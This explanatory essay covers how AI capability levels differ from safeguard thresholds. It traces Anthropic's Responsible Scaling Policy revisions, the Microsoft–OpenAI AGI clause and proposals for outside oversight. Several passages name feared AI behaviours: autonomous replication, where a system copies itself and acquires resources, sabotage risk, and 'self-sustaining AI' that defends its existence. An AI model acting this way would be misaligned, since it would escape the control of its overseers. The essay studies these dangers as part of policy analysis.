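One reply is to rate a model together with its tools. This works when the tools make the model better at its tasks. For example, a model that can search the web answers more questions correctly, so it may belong at a higher level. But the password to a company's training code may be the most dangerous thing a model has, even though it does not improve any test score.

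### How Anthropic separated its safety levels

Anthropic tried a single set of levels for both description and safeguards before moving to separate definitions. Under the September 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the label "ASL-3" both described a model and prescribed how to handle it.

In October 2024, Anthropic confined the term "ASL" to safeguards, so that it could target "specific capabilities, rather than broad model categories." Capability thresholds determined when the company had to strengthen its safeguards, and ASL standards set how strong they had to be. Each standard had two parts, deployment and security, which the company could apply separately. A single class of "ASL-3 models" would not have distinguished a model that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which required both parts of ASL-3,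 from one that could automate AI research, which required at least the security part.

The next change came in March 2025, when Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each ASL by the time it developed models at the one below. It did so because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels." This is the stacking problem again, since a model might be able to help a state weapons program long before it could automate AI research, or the other way around. Anthropic decided instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

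The separation proved useful in May 2025, when Anthropic activated stronger protections for its most advanced model before determining that the model needed them. Anthropic wanted the protections ready in case they became necessary, and wanted to start improving them early. Under the 2023 definition, calling the model ASL-3 would also have implied that it was known to be dangerous. Separate definitions let Anthropic take the precaution without making that claim.

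In February 2026, version 3 of the policy limited the term further. Anthropic still uses ASLs for its current safeguards, but it found that listing exact controls for future models was "overly rigid." For future thresholds, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. At the threshold for new biological weapons, for instance, a developer should argue that neither its products nor theft of its weights would make a catastrophic attack significantly more likely. GovAI notes that earlier versions of the policy had specified safeguards two steps ahead, although Anthropic never clearly defined the stricter ones.

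| Date | What "ASL" referred to | What called for stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Models and their safeguards | A model's reaching the next ASL |
| October 2024 | Safeguards | A separate capability threshold |
| March 2025 | Safeguards | A longer list of thresholds, which need not line up in levels |
| February 2026 | Present safeguards | A capability or usage threshold, with a safety argument in place of a fixed list of future controls |

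Anthropic now uses separate labels for a model's capabilities and for the safeguards the company applies. In July 2026, it described Claude Opus 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, meaning that the model might help people make known chemical or biological weapons, and gave it ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic invented the combined scale, so its decision to split it is good evidence that the scale was hard to use. But the company also had an interest in the change, because looser definitions gave it more freedom. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good safety argument. The history therefore supports separate definitions more strongly than it supports replacing lists of safeguards with arguments.

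### From an autonomy threshold to a checkpoint

The 2023 policy also had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation," which is roughly an AI system's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. The policy automatically required stricter safeguards for any model that reached this threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours.

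Reaching the checkpoint leads to more testing, including tests of whether the model can automate AI research. It also speeds up preparation, since Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. But reaching it does not by itself require stricter safeguards.

Anthropic explained that it originally chose replication because it wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It later concluded that the abilities it had in mind at first did not require ASL-3. The threshold therefore met the first half of the condition at best, because models could reach it without needing the safeguard. That made it a poor trigger for safeguards but still a reasonable trigger for tests. The change had a drawback, though, because a company can miss an aim more easily than it can ignore an automatic requirement.

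By July 2026, none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy was a general level of autonomy. The sabotage threshold depended on access and reliance as well as autonomy, and the threshold for automated research concerned one kind of work.

### The 2026 dispute over a weapons threshold

Defining a threshold separately doesn't guarantee that it's good. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon. The higher one, CB-2, is for new types of weapon. In April 2026, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors create and use weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

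Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not reach CB-2 because it was too weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and choosing between hypotheses. But it conceded that "under a very literal reading" of the definition, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help, since they made people more productive in general. A good search engine would also meet that standard. Anthropic had meant a much bigger change, like giving a weapons team constant access to one of the world's leading experts. It said it would probably revise the wording, and did so on 26 May.

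| | April 2026 wording (version 3.1) | May 2026 wording (version 3.3) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Functionally substitutes for scarce human expertise |
| Whom it helps | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| How far the help goes | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | The whole process of design and deployment, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
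| How bad the result could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic called the new wording a clarification and said that its reasons for placing earlier models below the threshold would still hold. But the change excludes some models and arguably adds others. A model that let a well-funded team do without a leading specialist, but only for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, would meet the May wording and arguably not the April one. A model that halved the time an expert team needed to build a far worse weapon, but still left the team needing its specialist, would meet only the April wording.

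The second case is closer to the models Anthropic has built since. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, assessed after the revision, did not reach CB-2, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." This is very close to the April wording and goes well beyond making people more productive. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also reports Anthropic's view that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. Unless the weapons in question would be much less destructive than the April wording required, the revision probably changed the result for Mythos 5, so "clarification" is too mild a word for it.

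If a model is at CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It also plans to identify the most worrying ways to make new weapons and advise policymakers on detecting them early. Anthropic later placed Mythos 5.1 below the revised threshold as well, again with some uncertainty.

Anthropic kept the phrase "significantly help" in CB-1, its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and continued to apply its CB-1 safeguards to Mythos Preview and the models that followed. Bello writes that Anthropic rewrote its threshold for these weapons, which could give the impression that CB-1 changed. Bello also quotes CeSIA, a French nonprofit, which objects that a safety floor is not a floor if each company can move it. That is a fair objection to a company controlling its own threshold, but it would apply equally to an AGI level that the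 company had defined.

The dispute does show that a specific threshold has to meet the same condition as a general one. The April wording failed the second half of that condition because it covered models that Anthropic thought did not need the safeguard. Because the threshold specified a particular danger, Anthropic could compare the wording with that danger and explain the mismatch, and outsiders could compare the two versions. Anthropic could also change the wording without making any new claim about its models' capabilities. If the safeguard had depended on Expert AGI, the company would have had to redefine Expert AGI or make an exception.

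### What Anthropic lost in precision

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, called the October 2024 update a step backward. It mainly criticized Anthropic for replacing precise definitions with more qualitative ones, which made the company's promises harder to check.

The policy's changelog supports this. The 2023 version specified how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's abilities, and set a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the next threshold. In 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with general requirements, such as matching the effort that a real attacker would make. It would also make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, rather than rely on tests specified in advance.

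Anthropic's practical reasons were that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. A review of the policy's first year had also found small violations, such as a set of tests that finished three days late. Anthropic added that it could not confidently estimate the sixfold buffer with its methods. This is its best argument, because a precise number is not much use if nobody can measure it. The late tests are a weaker reason for flexibility, and Anthropic responded to them by extending the interval between full assessments from three months to six.

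SaferAI's criticism, however, is about vagueness, not about separating models from safeguards. A company can define a specific danger precisely or define a general level so loosely that nobody knows who has reached it. Anthropic happened to separate its definitions and loosen them in the same update. The CB-2 dispute later gave SaferAI's criticism some support, because it arose from the phrase "significantly help," which was not defined by any measurement.

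### Dangers that no threshold names

A general threshold can cover dangers that are missing from every list, and the list in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a large gap. In 2024, the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic promised only to keep assessing them because it did not yet know where a threshold should be. According to GovAI, the February 2026 version no longer mentioned cyber operations. Less than two months later, Anthropic had a model that could break into major operating systems. The company restricted the model's release on its own judgment, noting that the policy had not required this.

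A rule based on general capability would at least have drawn attention to Mythos Preview, which was significantly more capable than any model in Anthropic's latest risk report. But it would not have shown that hacking was the problem or that letting defenders use the model first was a sensible response, both of which Anthropic learned from specific tests.

The 2024 policy suggests how general and specific measures can fill each other's gaps. It called for a full assessment when a model's scores in risky fields rose as much as they would with a fourfold increase in training compute, or when six months of improvements to the way Anthropic trained and used its models had accumulated. In a full assessment, Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat that carried substantial risk. This gives testers a reason to look for dangers that are not yet on the list, though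 only a general level would cover a danger that nobody imagines.

### Defining AGI apart from dangerous AI

Some researchers separate the definitions from the start. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this with ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, mathematics and several kinds of memory. They also define other kinds of AI by what each could do in the world:

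- Pandemic AI can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.
- Cyberwarfare AI can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Self-sustaining AI can keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- Recursive AI can do all the work of AI research and create much better systems without human input.

None of these follows from the definition of AGI. Most well-educated adults could not engineer a pandemic, so an AI could match them across all ten abilities without being pandemic AI. The imaginary virus program has a very dangerous skill but scores near zero. Weighting the abilities equally makes sense for describing a mind but not for measuring danger. A model that could not form long-term memories would lose a tenth of its possible score, even if it could still help someone design a pathogen in an afternoon.

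Hendrycks and colleagues describe dangerous kinds of AI but attach no duties or tests to them, so these categories can't serve as thresholds as they stand. Most would also activate safeguards too late. By the time a system can produce a pandemic pathogen by itself, it has probably been able to help a human attacker for a while. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold applies once a system can give that help.

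The separation also matters less at the top of the scale. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, which would almost certainly include biology and hacking. Any system at that level would need strict safeguards, but a much less capable system, such as the virus program, can need them too, so the level meets only the second half of the condition.

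## Who decides that a level has been reached

Anthropic was able to rewrite its weapons threshold in May 2026 because it owns the threshold. Who owns a scale matters little as long as the scale is used only for description. If two research institutes disagree about whether a model is at Expert AGI, readers can compare their reasons, and nobody has to do anything differently. Once money or a legal duty depends on the rating, whoever assigns it may have a reason to prefer a particular result.

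### What an owner can gain

An owner can serve its own interests by granting a label too early, withholding it or changing its definition, depending on the label's consequences. A company has a reason to claim it has built "AGI" if it can charge more for it, and to deny it if it would have to lock the system down. Tesla, which assigned its own software's level, had a reason to stay at Level 2.

When one scale both describes a system and activates safeguards, a developer can have reasons to report a high level and reasons to report a low one. Suppose a level 4 rating would bring a developer $50 million in extra sales, but the lockdown that the law requires at level 4 would cost it $80 million. The developer would lose $30 million overall, so it has a reason to report level 3 instead. Customers would then get a false description, and the public would lose the protection of the lockdown. If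 the sales depended on a descriptive label and the lockdown on a separate threshold, the developer would want to exaggerate the first finding and play down the second. Outsiders couldn't fully trust either report, but they would know to suspect the first of being too high and the second of being too low.

A self-serving change to a definition is harder to spot than a false test result, because every published score can stay accurate. Owners of a scale also change definitions because they discover that their first wording was bad, and outsiders may not be able to tell which kind of change they are seeing.

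Outside decision-makers have interests too. An official who approves a model that later helps in an attack will be blamed, while few people will notice if the official blocks a harmless one. Taking the decision away from a company may therefore replace the company's bias with a bias toward blocking models.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and for years their agreements attached money to a label of this kind, AGI. Whether AGI had been reached affected which technology Microsoft could use, for how long, and how the two companies divided revenue, according to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026). Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means AI that works largely on its own and does better than people at "most economically valuable work."

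That definition includes no test for whether a system meets it. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that economic value depends on things like wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Two companies could agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about whether a system was AGI, especially if the decision would reduce what one owed the other.

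At first the decision belonged to OpenAI, whose board was to determine when the company had reached AGI. A new agreement on 28 October 2025 added a check. Microsoft (2025) explained in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would then verify the declaration. A finding of AGI would have had these effects:

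| Term of the October 2025 agreement | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and exclusive access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud | Continue | End |
| Revenue-share agreement | Continues | Ends |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Last through 2030 at most | End |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Last through 2032 | Last through 2032 and include post-AGI models |
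| Limits on computing power if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself | Apply | No longer apply |

Almost all of these terms are commercial. Microsoft's rights to post-AGI models came with "appropriate safety guardrails," but the announcement does not specify them. The clause is therefore evidence of what happens when a label has financial consequences, but it provides little evidence about whether an AGI label could activate safeguards well.

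A finding that the level had been reached would have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, although Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, then roughly 27 percent, would have reduced its loss. For example, if the finding released OpenAI from $10 billion in future payments to Microsoft, Microsoft would recover about $2.7 billion through the higher value of its stake, leaving it about $7.3 billion worse off.

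The panel prevented OpenAI from granting the label alone, but OpenAI could still withhold it by not making a declaration for the panel to verify. Microsoft's announcement doesn't specify what test the panel would apply or who would choose its members. An impartial panel would have been a better judge than an interested party, but its members would still have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant.

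They never had to. On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. On 27 April, they announced new terms. In *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft (2026) wrote that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would keep its license to models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider.

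Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, compared the February and April statements and concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force. The published terms confirm this for the payments and the exclusive rights. The April announcement does not mention the expert panel or Microsoft's rights to research methods, so the best public evidence that no other trigger survived is a remark Brockman made in September.

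The companies had substituted dates, such as 2030, for a finding they might have fought over, and neither can gain by disputing whether a date has arrived. Dates work for dividing revenue but would work badly for safeguards, because nobody knows in what year a model will become dangerous.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman made the remark at a press briefing before the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to The New Stack's report, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman conceded that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept." He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to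 the AGI era."

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently been more dismissive, calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast, as Information Age reports. But Siegler notes that Altman, like Brockman, also suggested that people might look back on this moment as the time when AGI arrived.

Anyone could grant the label, because no contract or panel controlled it. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived." In the same post, he pointed out that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors and that 400,000 more were on the way. Huang may well have been sincere, but Nvidia sells hardware for building AGI, so it benefits when customers believe that the hardware works.

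People with less commercial interest in Astra were more cautious. Brockman had pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he was sure people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

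Astra's score also depended on whose software ran the model. Huxiu reports that Astra scored 62.71 percent with the foundation's standard setup, which let it keep written notes, and 98.55 percent with OpenAI's, which also preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. If the October 2025 panel had still existed and had relied on this test, it would have had to choose between the tester's setup and that of the company seeking the label.

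### Did the contract hold the label back?

The contract may have kept OpenAI from claiming AGI. OpenAI made no such claim while AGI had contractual effects. Those effects ended in April, and by September OpenAI's president was welcoming journalists to the AGI era.

OpenAI, however, had a financial reason to declare AGI early, because under the October 2025 terms a verified finding would have ended the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights. The contract might plausibly still have discouraged casual remarks, since a comment like Brockman's could have started a dispute with a major shareholder and cloud provider, or embarrassed OpenAI if the panel then disagreed. Neither announcement provides evidence that the contract had this effect.

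The model also changed between April and September. Astra was OpenAI's largest training run up to that point, and Brockman based his remarks on what it could do. Separating the effect of the new contract from that of the new model would require knowing what Brockman would have said about Astra under the old contract, or about an older model under the new one. If he had made a similar claim in the four months after the April announcement, when he had the new contract but not yet the new model to present, the case for the contract explanation would be stronger.

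OpenAI also did not officially declare AGI in September, when a declaration would no longer have had any contractual effect. If the contract had been the only obstacle, its removal should have led to more than the opinion of a single executive. OpenAI may have lost interest in a formal finding once it no longer brought any money, which would also fit Altman's view of the term.

The history of the contract is better evidence than the remarks. Two companies with excellent lawyers and a shared interest in avoiding a dispute added an expert panel to their AGI clause, then within six months stopped making their terms depend on AGI. Microsoft presented the new terms as simpler, more flexible and more certain. Lawmakers who want to attach a duty to AGI would face the same problem defining it, and they couldn't solve it by agreeing on a date.

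### When "superintelligence" means all AI

A government can also define a label too broadly for it to mark a threshold. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that describes the most advanced systems as doing "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence." Yet the order defines "Super Intelligence" as "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'", a definition that would include spam filters.

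Bello contrasts this with the usual meaning of superintelligence, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives as "smarter than humans across the board." If a law required government approval before anyone released a superintelligence, it would apply to every AI product on the market under the order's definition, but to no system now in use under Bengio's. Neither definition could pick out the few current models that might need closer checks, but Bengio's would at least start to apply if a much more capable system appeared.

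The US government has also urged other countries to adopt its term. In October, the chair of the International Monetary Fund's steering committee avoided both "AI" and "super intelligence" in a statement and referred to "advanced intelligence technologies."

Bello's objection is right about the word but does not rule out a legal threshold. Congress can define a term however it likes in its own laws, and a rule about hacking or biological weapons doesn't need the word "superintelligence". The confusion over the word mostly harms public debate. When Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence two months later, they meant systems far more capable than people, while the US government was using nearly the same term for all AI.

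Governments also move thresholds that already have consequences. In 2025, the US government revoked an order that had required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. China's draft rules for generative AI covered unreleased systems, but the final version, published in 2023, exempted them. Such changes may be easier to see, and to challenge in court or at an election, when a government sets the threshold.

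### How Anthropic decides

For now, companies control most safeguard thresholds for advanced AI. OpenAI's leadership decides whether a threshold has been reached after an internal group reviews the evidence. Anthropic involves more people, but its executives also make the main decision.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on what its models can do, which thresholds it believes they have crossed and how well its safeguards work. Staff write the report and collect criticism from colleagues and usually some outside experts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic will do about its models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors.

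The board and the Trust have to approve a report in advance only if Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk," the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. This exception makes sense because a company that uses its competitors' behavior to justify its own especially needs someone else to check the argument.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also settles questions about what the policy means. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, along with a record of what changed.

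Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them see each Risk Report without redactions, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside organization reviews whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but it does not judge whether the decisions were right.

Outside experts must review the substance of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic therefore decides whether the first condition is met. In April 2026, it partly addressed this by allowing the Trust to request an outside review at any time and to approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The findings of a mandatory review become public, but a review that the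 Trust requests can be private.

### Moving the threshold for automated research

Anthropic has revised the threshold that can activate this outside review. Under the April 2026 wording, a model could meet it by helping to double the rate of AI progress from what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI.

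Suppose AI systems have been improving by ten points a year. Good ideas then become harder to find, so people working alone would make only five points of progress a year, but AI tools keep the rate at ten. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI but no faster than before. This case could have met the April wording but does not meet the July wording.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for the change. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and steady progress might stay steady. The change also makes a mandatory outside review less likely, since a model below the threshold cannot meet the first condition for one. The public record contains no evidence that this was the motive. But a company that narrows the condition for its own inspection is asking outsiders to trust its judgment on the matters the inspection would cover.

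Anthropic has sometimes reduced the problem by committing to do the required work before deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. If a company has to do the work either way, it has less to gain from deciding that a model is just below the threshold.

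CeSIA, the French nonprofit that objected to safety floors each company can move on its own, would probably not be satisfied by any of this. Anthropic's public log lets outsiders see changes to a threshold but not prevent them. Still, a floor that nobody could move would have preserved the bad April wording of the weapons threshold. A better remedy would be to require someone outside the company to approve changes. A law could refer to a dated version of a company's policy, just as US crash-reporting rules refer to one edition of the driving levels. The company could then publish a revision whenever it liked, but its legal duties would stay the same until a regulator accepted the new text.

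Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties, rather than the companies themselves, eventually decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. It would also like countries to harmonize their standards of evidence, so that developers have no reason to look for the most lenient one.

### Proposals for outside owners

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports how 166 experts responded to 98 statements in late 2024. They generally thought that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also favored several types of threshold, each with its own purpose.

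Some of the companies want to create a joint body to take on this role. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said that it was working with other leading developers on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulatory organization that oversees US brokers and investment firms. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed something similar in July. The body would test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026).

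Under such a body, no company could quietly lower a threshold for itself, but all of them could agree to lower it together. The financial version guards against this because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and must approve most of its rule changes. Without a similar supervisor, an AI standards body would address CeSIA's complaint that each company can move its own threshold, but not the broader worry about the industry regulating itself.

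The day after OpenAI's statement, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute urged the US Senate to go further. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asks for binding safety standards for advanced AI set by the government, not AI companies, and for mandatory audits by independent organizations.

California's AI law, SB 53, takes a middle course. As described in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies can verify their claims. This makes it harder for a company to misreport a result, but the company can still choose the threshold for comparison. The EU's code of practice has the same limitation because it lets companies define their own risk tiers. *Trust but Verify* defends California's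 law as a way to gather evidence for stronger rules later, at a time when officials know less about the technology than the companies do.

Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

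| Arrangement | Who judges the models | What the judgment can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (law) | Companies, with government checks on their claims | Evidence for future policy |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Federal regulator, without binding safety standards | A block on a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Federal regulator | Permission to release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Federal regulator, with evaluators inside the companies | A block, or limits on how fast capabilities grow |
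| Finland–Norway call (leaders' statement) | Possibly a new international institution | A meeting of states |

The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would not give the coalition the binding standards it wants. It would still prevent a company from making the final decision, though officials would have less guidance from the law in deciding what counts as dangerous. The MONITOR Act differs in what happens if officials can't decide. If a developer needs approval, the model stays off the market while the case is undecided, but if a regulator only has the power to block, the model can go ahead until the regulator acts.

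The SAFE AI Act addresses a different weakness of outside ownership: the developer has most of the evidence. An evaluator who works inside the company can learn about a model months before its release, and about models the company uses only for its own research. But evaluators who spend years in a company may come to see its problems as the company does. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start.

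All three regulators would belong to the executive branch, which also produced the definition of "Super Intelligence." If Congress wanted a threshold to last beyond a change of president, it would have to write the essential parts of the definition into the law and let the regulator update the tests.

### A body that convenes states

The leaders of Finland and Norway have proposed giving responsibility for deciding that a level has been reached to a body above national governments. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September 2026, they ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to coordinate their standards. They also ask United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed."

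The first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore and the president of the European Commission, but nobody from the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading models. By late October, 29 countries and the Commission supported the call.

A meeting is a mild consequence, so the institution could tolerate some false alarms, and a developer would have less reason to dispute the finding. But Bello points out that states can't act together on a threshold unless they have defined it together and know that a model has crossed it. The call leaves both defining the threshold and detecting a crossing for later, and both would be hard without the cooperation of the two countries missing from the first list.

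### Separating assessment from management

Regulators of toxic chemicals faced a similar dispute in the early 1980s over who should assess the danger. Critics accused US agencies of adjusting their estimates of a chemical's danger to fit decisions they had already made. Congress commissioned a study from the National Research Council, which published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* in 1983.

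The council distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Assessors estimate how likely a chemical is to harm people, and how badly. Managers decide what to do about it, taking into account the law, the costs and the alternatives. An assessor might estimate that a solvent will cause one extra case of cancer for every 100,000 people exposed to it, and a manager would then decide whether that justifies a ban. The council recommended that agencies keep the two kinds of judgment clearly distinct, and that they put the assessment in writing and open it to public and scientific review before choosing a regulation.

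With AI, the same division would protect testers from pressure over the consequences of their results. If level 4 automatically triggers a lockdown, a tester who decides that a model has reached level 4 is also deciding to impose the lockdown, and executives who want to avoid it have a reason to dispute the test. If the tester reports only that the model completed 17 of 20 attack tasks and someone else applies the rule, executives can argue about the lockdown separately, where others can see the argument.

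The council knew that assessors also make choices that data alone can't settle, such as how to estimate the effect of a small dose on people from the effect of a large dose on rats. It wanted agencies to adopt guidelines for such choices in advance. For AI tests, guidelines could specify how many attempts a model gets, which tools it can use and whether a nearly successful attack counts. An owner that makes these choices after seeing the results can influence the finding without changing any definition.

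However, the council did not want assessors to work in isolation. It warned that moving them to a separate organization could cut off the conversations regulators need to interpret the results. Later committees developed this point. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that a description of risk should be designed to inform a particular decision, and *Science and Decisions* (2009) recommended that assessors begin by asking what options exist for reducing the risk. The council still wanted to keep the two kinds of judgment distinct and to stop managers from dictating the results.

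Testers can assess a model carefully and still answer the wrong question. Suppose a company is deciding whether to offer a model to the public or only to vetted laboratories. It asks testers to measure the model's knowledge of biology, and they report that it scores at the 95th percentile of specialists. But the company needs to know how much the model would help someone without training and whether a stranger could get around its safeguards. The testers could have examined both if they had known what the company was deciding.

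Even when a single scale's owner is completely impartial, a level may omit a fact that a decision depends on, because the person assigning a general level is not working on any particular decision. The solution is to tell assessors which safeguards are under consideration but give someone else the power to choose among them.

Anthropic's policy meets only part of this standard. Its assessors know which threats and thresholds they are working on, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to release the model. The Finland–Norway proposal would divide the work more clearly, with an institution reporting that a model had crossed a threshold and states deciding how to respond. The institution's assessors would still need to know what kind of response the states were considering, because stopping a release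 may require stronger evidence than calling a meeting.

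## What evidence each use requires

Unclear test results can lead to opposite conclusions on a descriptive scale and at a safeguard threshold. A system normally stays at the lower level of a descriptive scale until someone shows that it has reached the higher one. When a threshold concerns a dangerous capability, the developer may have to apply safeguards until someone shows that the model is below that threshold.

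### Two rules of proof

"Levels of AGI" bases a system's level on demonstrated performance. Morris and colleagues imagine a benchmark with a wide range of cognitive tasks. A system that passed most of them at the Competent standard, for example, would count as Competent AGI. Testers would keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. A system that kept passing could still have hidden weaknesses, but eventually these would be too unusual to matter in practice.

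To show that a system has not reached a level, a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Toby Walsh argued this way when he compared GPT-6 Astra with an eight-year-old.

These two tests can conflict. A system might pass 95 percent of the benchmark but fail tasks that almost anyone can do. A pass mark would resolve the conflict, but Morris and colleagues don't set one. They expect the mark to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

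Anthropic adopted the opposite rule in October 2024. Under that version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold," which meant strengthening its safeguards and checking whether the model needed even stricter ones. The case had to include:

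- an account of the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could use the model to cause harm;
- strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- a demonstration that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful enough results, even from a version without safety training;
- an informal forecast of how much the results might improve before the next full assessment.

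Anthropic expected that it might have to apply stricter safeguards for a long time to models not shown to be close to a threshold, only because it could not rule out the risk.

### One set of results, two findings

The two rules can disagree even when a level and a threshold have the same definition. Suppose a model reaches either one if it can complete at least 30 of 40 research tasks. Testers find that it completes 22 and fails eight. The other ten results are unclear because the grading software crashed on four tasks, and on six the model solved the problem but broke one of the task's rules.

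The true score could be anywhere from 22 to 32. The rule in "Levels of AGI" requires testers to show that the model can complete 30 tasks. They have shown only 22, so they correctly report "level not shown." Anthropic's 2024 rule requires them to show that the model cannot complete 30. It might complete 32, so they also correctly report "threshold not ruled out."

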